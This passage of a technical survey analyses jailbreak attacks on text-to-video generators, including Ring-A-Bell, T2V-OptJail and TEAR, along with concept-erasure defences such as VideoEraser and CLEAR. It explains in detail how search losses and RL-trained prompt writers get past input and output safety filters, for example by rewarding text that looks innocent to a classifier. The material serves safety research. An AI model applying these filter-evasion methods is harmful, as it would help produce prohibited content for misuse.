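Xu and colleagues also did not report how often the original requests produce nudity on AnimateDiff under the same rule, so it's impossible to tell how much the optimised tokens contributed. Their copy of AnimateDiff included a small fine-tuned add-on to the image model, which could make nudity more or less likely whatever the prompt. A clip counted as a success if just one of its 16 frames contained nudity, so each prompt had 16 chances to succeed.

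The effect extends beyond nudity. Xu and colleagues also used Ring-A-Bell's method to write 100 prompts for cars. In 78% of the resulting clips, an image classifier labelled at least one frame as one of 14 kinds of vehicle.

### What erasing the concept does to these prompts

The other columns of the table give results for AnimateDiff when a developer tries to stop it from generating nudity. SAFREE, an earlier defence, finds tokens whose vectors lie close to the banned concept and moves them away from it. A negative prompt names the concept and steers each denoising step away from it. The Prompting4Debugging prompts that keep the original request succeeded 57.85% of the time with or without the negative prompt.

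VideoEraser, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, works on both the text vectors and the denoising. Write $e_e$ for the average vector of the banned concept and $e_p$ for that of the prompt. The matrix

$$P_e^\perp=I-\frac{e_e e_e^\top}{e_e^\top e_e}$$

removes whatever part of a vector points toward the concept. The program hides each token $i$ in turn, recomputes the prompt's average vector as $e_p^{\setminus i}$, and calculates

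$$d_i=\frac{\|P_e^\perp e_p^{\setminus i}\|}{\|P_e^\perp e_p\|}$$

A ratio above 1 means the prompt moves away from the concept when the token is missing. If the ratio is at least 1.01, the program treats the token as a trigger and projects the concept out of its vector.

Hiding the word "balloon" in an ordinary sentence about a balloon should change the ratio a lot. An optimised string may spread the concept over many tokens, so hiding any one of them changes the ratio little. That would explain why this stage did poorly by itself, with 61% to 67% of Ring-A-Bell's prompts still succeeding.

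The second stage acts during denoising. Let $\epsilon(z)$ be the noise that the network predicts without any text, $\epsilon(z,E_p')$ its prediction given the corrected prompt, and $\epsilon(z,E_e)$ its prediction given the banned concept. The program uses

$$\epsilon(z)+w\big[(\epsilon(z,E_p')-\epsilon(z))-\mu(\epsilon(z,E_e)-\epsilon(z))\big]$$

where $w$ sets how closely the video follows the prompt and $\mu$ sets how hard the program pushes away from the concept. This stage doesn't need to work out which token is responsible. Without the first stage, it cut Ring-A-Bell's success to between 36% and 42%, and the two together cut it to between 26% and 35%.

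Transferred prompts may make a defence look stronger than it is, because they weren't tuned against the defended model. Farashah and colleagues tested a defence called GLoCE on an image generator. Published prompts from three attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time on average, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 38% of the time when it could search for prompts against the defended model itself.

### Results with other encoders

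Evidence from video generators that use T5 or a language model is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues tested three of them with a set of prompts called Ring-A-Bell and with their own detailed requests for nudity. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, made a similar comparison on Wan 2.2 and CogVideoX. Both teams report the share of frames with nudity. The ratio in the last column roughly adjusts for differences in how readily the generators produce nudity.

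| Video generator | Test by | Ring-A-Bell set | Direct requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | Ye and colleagues | 30.25% | 57.10% | 0.53 |
| CogVideoX-2B | Xie and colleagues | 31.8% | 56.14% | 0.57 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Ye and colleagues | 42.50% | 61.80% | 0.69 |
| HunyuanVideo | Ye and colleagues | 69.85% | 78.08% | 0.89 |
| Wan 2.2-5B | Xie and colleagues | 69.6% | 67.3% | 1.03 |

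CogVideoX's 30% and AnimateDiff's 93% were counted under different rules, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the effect disappears when the encoder changes. If every clip had nudity in 15 of its 49 frames, the rate would be 31% by frames and 100% under Xu and colleagues' rule, which counts a clip if even one frame contains nudity.

The prompts may not be the same either. Ye and colleagues describe their Ring-A-Bell set as short, stylised prompts for explicit artwork, and Xie and colleagues describe theirs as paraphrases that evoke a concept without naming it. Neither description seems to fit the output of Ring-A-Bell's token search. If these sets contain readable sentences, the table shows that readable sentences work on T5, as expected, but provides no evidence about optimised strings.

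The text encoder also can't be the whole explanation, because results vary too much among generators with similar encoders. CogVideoX-2B and CogVideoX-5B share a text encoder, but with the same prompts, the share of frames containing nudity was 12 percentage points higher for the larger model. Wan uses another version of T5, and its rate is more than twice that of CogVideoX-2B. An extra CLIP encoder isn't necessary for a high rate either, since Wan doesn't have one and its rate is as high as that of HunyuanVideo, which does.

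Farashah and colleagues ran MMA-Diffusion's optimised prompts on two image generators, and 93.2% succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 43.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. A drop is expected because the newer model adds a T5 encoder, but it also keeps two CLIP encoders and differs in training data and architecture. The prompts therefore kept about half of their success rate on a new generator with a partly new encoder, and the experiment doesn't show which of those two changes caused the drop. Success rates for Ring-A-Bell and Prompting4Debugging also fell in the same paper, but the percentages imply that the two models received different numbers of prompts.

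### Erased video generators with other encoders

Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, tested Prompting4Debugging on CogVideoX-2B after applying Ye and colleagues' retraining. Direct requests still produced nudity in 19.63% of frames, and the attack raised this only to 20.45%. They used the version that inserts optimised tokens into the request. If they reused the published prompts, which were tuned to Stable Diffusion, those tokens had almost no effect with T5, CogVideoX's text encoder. If they instead ran a new search on CogVideoX, it failed, and the result has no bearing on transfer.

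Their own method raised the rate further, to 28.90%, by optimising vectors instead of a prompt. It keeps the model's weights fixed and learns vectors for a few made-up tokens, using the denoising error on reference clips and a second term that compares the predicted clip directly with the reference. Users couldn't type these tokens into a video service, but moving a learned vector to another model is a useful test of whether the two models' encoder spaces match, because the vector belongs entirely to one encoder's space.

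Xie and colleagues moved these tokens between retrained models. Tokens learned on CogVideoX-2B raised the nudity rate on CogVideoX-5B, which has the same encoder, from 11.12% to 12.92%. Tokens from the two CogVideoX models lowered the rate on Wan 2.2 from 18.64% to 15.80% and 17.24%. Tokens from Wan left the rate on CogVideoX-5B nearly unchanged, at 11.00%.

This pattern would be expected if the encoder is responsible for the effect, but the gain within the CogVideoX family is tiny. Tokens learned on CogVideoX-5B itself reached only 12.40%, less than those transferred from the smaller model, so differences of this size may be mostly chance. Xie and colleagues attribute the failure on Wan to the combination of its different encoder and different denoising method, but their experiment can't separate the two causes.

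In the same paper, the Ring-A-Bell set produced nudity in 11.37% of frames on the retrained CogVideoX-2B, fewer than the 19.63% for direct requests. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern on both sizes of CogVideoX, but the order reversed on their retrained HunyuanVideo, where the Ring-A-Bell set produced nudity in 20.71% of frames and direct requests in 12.73%. A defence can therefore handle the detailed requests it was trained on and still miss shorter or more oblique ones.

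### Changing only the encoder

Defences that edit only the encoder provide better evidence that it matters. Farashah and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the encoder's vectors for explicit prompts from those for matched harmless prompts, while adjusting the encoder until the network could no longer tell them apart. This reduced the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's prompts from 93.2% to 1.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 43.3% to 5.4% on version 3.5. The edited encoders from version 3.5 also reduced the success of attacks on FLUX.1, another image generator, without retraining.

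Xie and colleagues did something similar on video generators in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*. Their method, CLEAR, picks one layer of the T5 encoder and subtracts the part of the signal that represents the concept. On Wan 2.2, CLEAR reduced the share of frames with nudity from 67.3% to 11.1% for direct requests and from 69.6% to 25.6% for the Ring-A-Bell set. On CogVideoX-2B, the Ring-A-Bell rate fell only from 31.8% to 22.2%.

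These experiments show that a prompt's content reaches the generator through the encoder and that changing the encoder can block it. But both teams edited the encoder specifically to remove the concept, whereas an ordinary replacement encoder would still encode the meaning of "balloon". The results therefore don't show that a prompt tuned to CLIP keeps its meaning in T5.

None of these papers compares two video generators that differ only in their text encoder. That comparison would take a lot of compute, because a generator is trained on one encoder's vectors, and changing the encoder means retraining at least part of the generator. A researcher could run a test that takes less compute, without generating any videos, by putting MMA-Diffusion's 1,000 prompts and the requests they came from through T5 and measuring how many pairs are still close together. This would test whether the prompts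 meet the first half of the transfer condition. Running the same pairs on CogVideoX would then test the second half.

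## What does a prompt search built for video try to achieve?

The image-generator searches above could not measure whether an object stays on screen for one frame or a whole clip, because their feedback came from text vectors, noise predictions, single images or refusals. *T2V-OptJail* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presented the first optimisation attack designed for video generators. A program submits a prompt and scores the resulting video, and a language model then tries to write a prompt with a better score. The attack is black-box because the score uses only the target system's refusals and videos, plus public models that the attacker can run.

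An earlier version of the paper, *Jailbreaking the Text-to-Video Generative Models* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), used a simpler score. Comparing the two versions helps show what each part of the method does.

### The four terms of the loss

The score is a loss, so lower is better. For an original request $P$ and a candidate prompt $P^*$, it is

$$\mathcal L(P^*)=\lambda F+\gamma\,(1-J)+(1-s_{\text{prompt}})+\beta\,(1-s_{\text{video}})$$

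with published weights $\lambda=3$, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$.

$F$ is the filter penalty, which is 1 if the target system blocks the candidate, either by refusing the prompt or by withholding the video, and 0 if it doesn't. A candidate that nearly passes the filter gets the same penalty as any other blocked candidate.

$J$ is the share of frames that resemble the original request. For a video with $n$ frames $f_1,\dots,f_n$,

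$$J=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\big[\mathrm{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(f_t,P)>\delta\big]$$

CLIP compares each frame with the text of the request, and the frame counts as a match if the similarity is above a threshold $\delta$. The paper's implementation details list the three weights but not $\delta$. The value matters because a low threshold might let an empty park match "a red balloon over a park", while a high one might exclude a frame with a small but visible balloon. The order of the frames makes no difference, so four matching frames in a row count the same as four scattered ones.

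The last two terms are cosine similarities between CLIP text vectors. $s_{\text{prompt}}$ compares the candidate prompt with the original request. $s_{\text{video}}$ compares the request with a caption of the finished video, generated by the captioning model VideoLLaMA2. The caption can reflect things that the frame count misses. If the user asked for a drifting balloon and the video shows one bursting, most frames may still match, but the caption should mention the burst.

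The search only looks for videos that resemble the request, and no term in its objective measures whether they are harmful. GPT-4o and human judges decide that afterwards. This makes the success rates a little more trustworthy, because the search could not exploit the judges' quirks. JANUS, by contrast, rewards prompts according to a detector's rating.

Some of the terms conflict. Wording closer to the request is usually easier for an input filter to detect, so a better $s_{\text{prompt}}$ raises the risk of a block. A larger frame share similarly raises the risk that the output filter blocks the clip. Suppose that filter checks 4 random frames out of 16 and detects every balloon. It would miss a clip with 4 balloon frames about 27% of the time, but a clip with 12 balloon frames only once in 1,820 times. A search can therefore achieve a high $J$ only where the output filter is weak or absent,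 or where its classifier doesn't recognise the content.

### Two balloon prompts

Candidate A gets past the filters, and the balloon appears in 4 of the video's 16 frames. The candidate's similarity to the request is 0.80. The caption's similarity to the request is 0.27, about the average Liu and colleagues report for Open-Sora. Candidate B is closer to the request, at 0.95, but a filter blocks it.

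B has no video to score, and the published formula doesn't cover this case. In their evaluation, Liu and colleagues treat a blocked prompt as if it had produced an all-black video. If the search does the same, no frame matches, and the caption's similarity might be 0.20.

| Term | A: passes, balloon in 4 of 16 frames | B: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter penalty | 3 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Frame share | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
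| Prompt similarity | 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 |
| Caption similarity | 2 × (1 − 0.27) = 1.46 | 2 × (1 − 0.20) = 1.60 |
| Loss | 2.41 | 5.65 |

The filter penalty accounts for 3 of the 3.24 points between the candidates. It matters even more if the program skips the video terms for blocked prompts, as in the first version of the paper. B's loss is then 3.05, but without the penalty it would be 0.05, far lower than A's.

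The first version set both weights to 1 and had no frame term. Under that loss, A scores 0.93 and B scores 1.05, so A, the prompt that works, is only slightly ahead. If A's similarity to the request had been 0.65 instead of 0.80, B would have scored better even though it was blocked. With a penalty of 3, this should rarely happen.

When two prompts both pass, the penalty is zero for each, so the other terms determine the choice between them. The caption term has the largest remaining weight, but the frame share may well have more influence because caption similarity hardly varies. Average caption similarity in the paper ranges from 0.240, for the weakest attack on Kling, to 0.269, for T2V-OptJail on Open-Sora. Doubling that difference gives 0.058, slightly less than the 0.0625 from one extra matching frame in 16. This is only a rough guide, because individual videos will differ more than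 averages do.

### The search loop

Each round starts from the best prompt so far. GPT-4o, the attacker model, writes a new version meant to keep the meaning and lower the loss, then writes five slightly reworded variants of it. The program submits all six, computes a loss for each, and uses the average to decide which prompt the next round starts from. The search stops after 20 rounds or when the loss no longer improves, so it may submit up to 120 prompts for a single request.

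GPT-4o rewrites whole sentences, so the resulting prompts are readable, although Liu and colleagues call the method a search over tokens. The prompts can also be surprisingly direct. In one of the paper's two Kling examples, the successful prompt describes the same violent act as the blocked one in nearly the same words. Either Kling's filter was sensitive to trivial changes in wording, or it didn't always make the same decision about the same prompt.

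The variants address a problem that Liu and colleagues describe in the first version. When they submitted the same jailbreak prompt repeatedly, some videos were unsafe and others were harmless. Generation starts from random noise, so a prompt can get a good score by luck. If five close paraphrases also do well, luck is a less likely explanation.

The published rule for choosing a prompt doesn't work as written. With $Q$ for the prompt being chosen and $R$ for the prompts being averaged, it is

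$$\arg\min_{Q\in\mathcal V_j}\ \Big[\tfrac{1}{K+1}\sum_{R\in\mathcal V_j}\mathcal L(R)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal V_j$ contains the new prompt from round $j$ and its $K=5$ variants. The rule is supposed to pick the member with the lowest average loss, but it averages over the whole set, so all six members get the same value and the rule cannot select one.

The first version of the paper suggests a sensible reading. There the average over a prompt and its variants replaces the prompt's own score, and the search compares prompts from different rounds:

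$$\bar{\mathcal L}_j=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{P\in\mathcal V_j}\mathcal L(P),\qquad j_{\text{best}}=\arg\min_j\ \bar{\mathcal L}_j$$

Suppose the prompt from round 7 has a loss of 2.0. Two of its five variants have a loss of 2.2 each, and filters block the other three, which get 5.6 each. The average across all six prompts is 3.87. The prompt from round 8 has a loss of 2.4, and its five variants all pass the filters with a loss of 2.5 each, so the average is 2.48. The search continues from round 8 because its average is lower, even though round 7 produced the prompt with the lowest loss.

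On this reading, the filter penalty also disfavors prompts that pass the filter only in one exact wording. Each blocked variant adds 3/6 = 0.5 to the average through the penalty alone, as much as if the balloon disappeared from half the frames of all six videos.

It's also possible that the program only took the best of the six prompts. The variants would then be five extra attempts, and the averaging would have no effect.

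### Results on 700 requests

Liu and colleagues drew 50 prompts at random from each of T2VSafetyBench's 14 categories. As one baseline for T2V-OptJail, they submitted the benchmark prompts unchanged. Another baseline, the Divide-and-Conquer Attack, did worse than the unchanged prompts on all four generators.

| Generator | Unchanged prompts, GPT-4o | T2V-OptJail, GPT-4o | Gain in points | Unchanged prompts, human | T2V-OptJail, human | Gain in points |
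|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 1.5 | 47.7% | 55.9% | 8.2 | 50.6% | 57.6% | 7.0 |
| Luma 1.0 | 32.9% | 43.0% | 10.1 | 37.9% | 46.7% | 8.8 |
| Kling 1.0 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 8.6 | 26.7% | 36.1% | 9.4 |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 55.7% | 67.1% | 11.4 | 58.7% | 68.7% | 10.0 |

The gains of 11.4 and 10.0 points reported in the abstract both come from Open-Sora. Across the three commercial services, the average gain is 9.0 points as judged by GPT-4o and 8.4 as judged by humans.

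Open-Sora has no filters of its own, so Liu and colleagues added two. One uses CLIP to classify the prompt, and the other uses an image classifier to check sampled frames for "not safe for work" content. These filters don't seem to have blocked much. The unchanged prompts succeeded 55.7% of the time, close to the 58.0% average that Miao and colleagues had measured on Open-Sora without filters, though the comparison is loose because the two tests used different samples of the benchmark. If the filters rarely blocked anything, part of the 11.4-point gain may come from prompts that Open-Sora could depict more clearly, rather than from getting past a filter.

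T2V-OptJail's problem definition assumes that a filter blocks the original request, but in the experiment, between 29% and 56% of the requests worked without any search. Some of these were probably the benchmark's ready-made jailbreak prompts. If all of them still worked after the search, then the search succeeded on 26% of the remaining requests on Open-Sora, 16% on Pika, 15% on Luma and 12% on Kling. These percentages show what the search adds more clearly than the overall success rates do.

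The comparison is also between a long search and a fixed prompt. The same prompt can give different videos, so resubmitting each benchmark prompt many times would also have raised its success rate. Trying a hundred random paraphrases would have done so too. The paper tests neither, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the loss and how much from the number of attempts.

Success rates varied widely by category and service. The search succeeded for 96% of public-figure requests and 22% of copyright requests on Pika, compared with 32% of public-figure requests and 90% of copyright requests on Luma. For pornography, it succeeded much less often on the commercial services (10% on Luma, 12% on Kling and 30% on Pika) than on Open-Sora (52%). Each category has only 50 requests, so one request changes the rate by two percentage points. Liu and colleagues report results for the unchanged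 prompts only as an average over all categories, so Luma's 90% for copyright could mean that the search was good at finding prompts that worked, or that Luma hardly policed copyright in the first place.

The three categories that depend on a sequence of frames were no harder than the rest. In these categories, T2V-OptJail averaged 56% on Pika, 42% on Luma, 35% on Kling and 71% on Open-Sora, each within about four points of its overall rate on that generator.

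The paper also reports that T2V-OptJail's videos match the original requests better than videos from the unchanged prompts do, with an average caption similarity of 0.269 against 0.259 on Open-Sora. This is not independent evidence of quality, because blocked prompts count as black videos, so an attack that avoids more blocks gets a higher average even if its videos are no more faithful to the requests.

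All four generators date from 2024, and later attack papers test newer ones. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (2025) tests Luma Ray2, Veo 2, Hailuo and Sora 2, and Peng and colleagues include Veo 3.1.

Two later papers tested T2V-OptJail again. *SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences that shares authors with T2V-OptJail, used 280 requests from the same benchmark. T2V-OptJail succeeded 59.29% of the time and the unchanged prompts 54.29%, a difference of 14 requests. An adapted version of AutoDAN, an attack originally designed for chatbots, did slightly better than both, at 61.07%. *TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limited every attack on CogVideoX-5B to the same small number of queries. T2V-OptJail was the best of the older methods at five queries but not at ten.

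### What the parts contribute

The clearest ablation, meaning a test with one component removed, concerns the variants. All rates here are GPT-4o's.

| Generator | Unchanged prompts | Search without variants | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 1.5 | 47.7% | 51.7% | 55.9% |
| Luma 1.0 | 32.9% | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Kling 1.0 | 29.3% | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 55.7% | 61.1% | 67.1% |

The variants account for about half of the total gain on three of the generators and about 40% on Kling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to more robust prompts. However, the full search submits six prompts per round, while the search without variants submits one. If the program took the best of each six, the improvement could come entirely from the extra attempts. A fairer test would give the search without variants six times as many rounds. Another useful test would submit one prompt six times with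 different random noise and average the scores, which would measure consistency directly without paraphrases.

In the first version of the paper, adding variants helped up to five and made little difference after that. Adding rounds helped up to 20, and gains beyond that were marginal. The plot for rounds covers roughly 14 to 26, so it doesn't show how well a search works with only three or four rounds, which is the most that many attackers could run.

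Liu and colleagues also varied the loss weights in their tests on Open-Sora. A higher filter penalty $\lambda$ raised the success rate and lowered the caption similarity. A higher caption weight $\beta$ did the opposite. This fits the conflict within the loss, since prompts that are less likely to be blocked tend to describe the request less exactly.

The paper lists the frame weight $\gamma$ among the settings it varies, but its main text shows no results for it. The frame share, the only term that rewards content for staying on screen, is therefore not properly tested. The closest available test is a comparison with the paper's first version, which had no frame term. That version's success rates were 53.6% on Pika, 40.3% on Luma, 34.7% on Kling and 64.4% on Open-Sora, and the second version's were 2.3 to 3.2 points higher. But the weights also changed between versions, and the filter penalty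 rose relative to the caption weight. The second version has higher success and slightly lower caption similarity on every generator, which a larger filter penalty alone would produce.

The improvement is also oddly consistent. GPT-4o's success rate rose in 45 of the 56 combinations of generator and category, stayed the same in 11 and fell in none. Both the search and the video generators involve chance, so a new run would normally do worse in at least a few categories. The second version may have built on the prompts from the first, in which case part of the improvement comes from searching longer.

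### Does attention concentrate on a few words?

Liu and colleagues justify the frame share with a claim about attention, the mechanism through which the prompt influences the video. At each denoising step, the network gives every token of the prompt a weight for each part of the video, and these weights add up to 1. Let $A_{t,i}$ be the weight of token $i$ for frame $t$. The claim is that for certain frames there is a small set of tokens $S_t$, out of the $N$ in the prompt, with

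$$\sum_{i\in S_t}A_{t,i}\approx 1,\qquad |S_t|\ll N$$

If those tokens carry the prohibited idea, the frame is likely to show it. In the balloon example, the frames that put nearly all their weight on the word "balloon" would be the ones with a balloon in them. Liu and colleagues write that they observed this effect but report no measurements of it.

Attention often does concentrate, though not necessarily on meaningful words. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Stable Diffusion 1.4, more than 80% of the attention for ordinary prompts went to the marker that the encoder puts before the first word. The encoder reads from left to right, so this marker contains no information about the prompt.

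*Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar concentration on the opening marker in two video generators, Mochi and HunyuanVideo. Mochi's encoder reads in both directions, so the marker can contain a summary of the whole prompt. When Wen and colleagues removed all the other tokens' vectors, Mochi still made a very similar video in the example they show. This satisfies the formula with only the opening marker in $S_t$. But if every frame depends on the same marker, the concentration can't explain why a balloon appears in some frames and not in others.

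The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the attention weight on a word rises where its object appears. *TempoControl* (2025) uses this relationship to control when an object enters a video. *AttentionBender* (2026) shows the same relationship in Wan, where attention to the word "horse" is highest in the area the horse will occupy. Both papers follow one word across the video. A word's weight can rise and fall with its object and still be a small part of the total.

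A large attention weight doesn't prove that a token matters, either. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. At each denoising step, they blocked attention to the position that received the most in each part of a middle layer. Over 553 prompts, the average score for how well the image matched the text changed by 0.0005, indistinguishable from zero. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, found that in each of three image generators, a single position dominated only about 3% to 5% of the attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel. In the two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, attention tended to collect at structural positions such as the boundary between text and image or a corner of the picture.

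SafeCA is the only one of these studies to use jailbreak prompts. Liang and colleagues recorded attention for 128 jailbreak prompts and 128 harmless ones, and the two groups became easier to tell apart in later denoising steps and deeper layers. But they averaged the features over the whole video, so the result doesn't show which words influenced which frames.

T2V-OptJail would work the same way if the claim were false, because its loss doesn't include attention weights and CLIP is applied to the finished frames, whatever caused their content. A simpler justification for the frame share is that a viewer can easily miss something brief, such as a balloon that is on screen for a fraction of a second. Harmful content in generated videos tends to be brief, according to *T2VShield* (2025), another paper by some of the same researchers.

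## How can an attack reward content that lasts or unfolds over time?

Papers on video attacks use "temporal" for at least three properties. Persistence means that the prohibited content appears in many frames. Temporal coherence means that successive frames follow one another smoothly and plausibly. Event order matters when a viewer can recognise an event only from the sequence of frames. T2V-OptJail's frame share ignores the order of frames, so a search can use it to look for a balloon that stays on screen, but not to distinguish a growing balloon from a shrinking one.

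### One balloon, four clips

Suppose a service allows videos of balloons but forbids showing anyone inflate one. A 16-frame clip shows a balloon growing from 1 cm to 16 cm wide, one centimetre per frame. An editor makes three more clips from the same frames: one in random order, one in reverse, and one that repeats a single frame 16 times.

| Clip | Frames with a balloon | Average change in width per frame | Event |
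|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 16 | 1 cm | Balloon inflates |
| Shuffled | 16 of 16 | About 5.7 cm | None |
| Reversed | 16 of 16 | 1 cm | Balloon deflates |
| One frame repeated | 16 of 16 | 0 cm | None |

If CLIP recognises the balloon in every frame, all four clips get a perfect frame share, although only one shows the forbidden act. The change in width is a crude measure of coherence. It exposes the shuffled clip, but it rates the frozen clip as the best of the four and can't separate inflating from deflating. (The caption term in T2V-OptJail's loss might still catch the difference.)

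The reversed clip is a better test of event order than the shuffled one. A viewer who sees a balloon at different sizes in random order might still guess that somebody inflated it. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) similarly argues that shuffling the frames in video question answering doesn't necessarily remove the answer, and that a proper test needs a reordering that shows a different but equally plausible event.

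### Attacks that score each property

Fang and colleagues counted persistence separately when they compared attacks on CogVideoX-5B. With ten queries per request, T2V-OptJail got the requested content on screen for 77.1% of 70 requests, but the content also persisted for only 57.1%. The Divide-and-Conquer Attack got the content on screen less often (72.9%), but its rate with persistence was higher (61.4%). This is odd because T2V-OptJail is the method whose loss includes a frame share. It possibly happened because the experiment fixed each method's list of prompts in advance, so T2V-OptJail's prompts may not have been optimized for frame share on CogVideoX's own videos. The paper uses "persistence" and "continuity" for the same condition and doesn't state how many frames satisfy it.

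*TempJail* (2026), an attack on generators that animate a supplied picture, criticises earlier methods for targeting static harmful content in a few frames. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) comes closer to rewarding an event, because its search gives a high reward only if a judge considers the whole clip harmful while each of eight sampled frames looks safe. Removing the frame check made the clips more harmful, but the filters routinely caught them. When the whole-clip judge was removed instead, the clips passed every filter but contained almost none of the prohibited content. Peng and colleagues' boundary-state search instead exploits the generator's tendency toward continuity.

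### How TEAR trains its prompt writer

*TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the video score to train a language model that writes jailbreak prompts. The model is trained once and can then write a prompt for any request, whereas T2V-OptJail starts a new search for each one. The paper, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, assumes that the attacker is a developer looking for weaknesses before releasing a model.

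Training starts with examples. A language model rewrites prohibited requests as a series of events in time order, each of them harmless when read alone. He and colleagues keep a rewritten prompt only if a text judge rates it safe and a video judge rates the resulting video unsafe. They then fine-tune Llama-3, an open language model, to produce the rewritten prompt $p_t$ from the original request $p_s$ and a fixed instruction $I$:

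$$\mathcal L_{\text{ini}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log p(p_t\mid p_s,I)\big]$$

This is ordinary next-word training, in which the model learns to imitate the time-ordered style. Videos influence the training only through the removal of unsuccessful examples.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes a prompt, a video generator turns it into a clip, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring prompts more likely in future. One part of the score depends only on the text:

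$$R_{\text{pmt}}=\alpha_1\,(1-g_t(p_t))+\alpha_2\,\frac{g_r(p_t)+1}{2}$$

Here $g_t$ is a hate-speech classifier's confidence that the prompt is hateful, so the first term rewards text that looks innocent. The second term rewards the model for continuing to write in the style of a selected group of time-ordered examples, and is unrelated to safety. It uses $g_r$, the cosine similarity between the prompt and the average of those examples.

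The other part of the score depends on the video $v$:

$$R_{\text{con}}=\min\!\Big(\beta,\ \frac{g_{gc}(p_s,v)-\gamma_1}{\theta_1}+\frac{g_{ic}(v)-\gamma_2}{\theta_2}\Big)$$

$g_{gc}$ measures how well the video matches the original request, and $g_{ic}$ measures the video's internal consistency without using the request. The constants $\gamma$ and $\theta$ shift and scale the two scores so that they can be added, and $\beta$ caps the sum so that the model gets no extra reward for raising an already good score.

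The full objective adds both rewards and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model:

$$\mathbb E\Big[R_{\text{pmt}}+R_{\text{con}}-\lambda\log\frac{G_\delta(p_t\mid p_s)}{G_{\text{initial}}(p_t\mid p_s)}\Big]$$

$G_\delta$ is the model in training and $G_{\text{initial}}$ is the version that reinforcement learning started from. If $G_\delta$ is ten times as likely as $G_{\text{initial}}$ to write a prompt, the penalty lowers that prompt's reward by about $2.3\lambda$. This makes the model less likely to produce strange text that the scoring models wrongly rate highly. It also keeps the model close to the time-ordered style, as $g_r$ does.

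Such pressure could have made all the prompts alike, so He and colleagues measured how much they differed. The average dissimilarity between prompts (one minus cosine similarity) was between 0.69 and 0.73 in each category, so the model was not writing every prompt to one formula.

The trained model's attack prompt is a first draft. Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts video input, revises it using the clip and feedback from both judges. The feedback includes a score, an explanation and a suggested change. The revision can repeat for several rounds.

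### Can the video reward see the order of events?

The weights for $g_{gc}$ and $g_{ic}$ come from VideoReward. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduced this scoring model to help developers improve their generators. Twelve generators made 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts. Professional annotators then compared 182,000 pairs of these videos, choosing the better one separately for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. VideoReward learned to predict these choices and gives a video a separate score on each criterion.

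The model computes its visual and motion scores from the video before processing any text, so they cannot depend on the prompt. TEAR's paper doesn't specify which scores it uses, but $g_{gc}$ is presumably the prompt score and $g_{ic}$ the motion score. If so, the "temporal" half of the reward predicts how much people would like the motion.

VideoReward was also never trained on the kind of request TEAR gives it, because its developers removed unsafe prompts from the training data. The data cover animals, food, buildings and similar subjects. VideoReward may well recognise violence anyway, since its underlying vision-language model was trained on much more than those videos, but nobody has measured how well it ranks videos of prohibited content.

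*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether VideoReward is sensitive to the order of events. It took 1,000 clips with a lot of motion, cut each into six segments and rearranged the segments so that none stayed in place. VideoReward preferred the original to the shuffled copy 60.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Human raters chose the original in all 45 pairs they saw. VideoReward was still the best of the nine scoring models tested. Given 32 frames per clip, it reached 66.1%.

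VideoReward did better with defects that don't involve frame order. When Li and colleagues made the motion stutter by holding frames, it chose the smooth version 71.6% of the time. When they generated the same prompt with 8 denoising steps instead of 50, it chose the 50-step version 78.5% of the time, close to the human rate of 84%. For the balloon clips, it should be fairly good at rejecting a badly drawn balloon, somewhat worse at rejecting a jerky one, and poor at detecting frames that are out of order.

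The same paper trained a small version of Wan 2.2 with VideoReward as the reward. The generator's average score on a broad benchmark rose from 47.3 to 49.0, but its score for producing motions in the requested order went from 19.9% to 17.1%. The difference is about five videos in 181, so it's safer to call it no improvement than a decline. The generator's score for changing objects' positions as the prompt asks rose from 27.5% to 47.8%, so training with VideoReward can improve how a generator handles some kinds of change over time. TEAR trains a prompt writer instead of a generator, though, so this result may not apply to it.

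### Results on 390 requests

He and colleagues used 65 requests in each of six categories: violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content. GPT-4o judged the videos. The comparison included FLIRT and ART, two image-generator methods that the team adapted to video. The last column gives the lowest pass rate among three text filters for the prompts used on HunyuanVideo.

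| Prompts | Success on HunyuanVideo | Success on Wan 2.2 | Lowest text-filter pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmless prompts | 2.6% | 2.3% | 98.3% |
| UVD, an earlier method for unsafe video | 29.0% | 31.0% | 90.2% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 40.8% | 37.2% | 51.0% |
| ART | 52.6% | 49.7% | 92.2% |
| FLIRT | 57.2% | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| TEAR | 82.3% | 80.5% | 95.6% |

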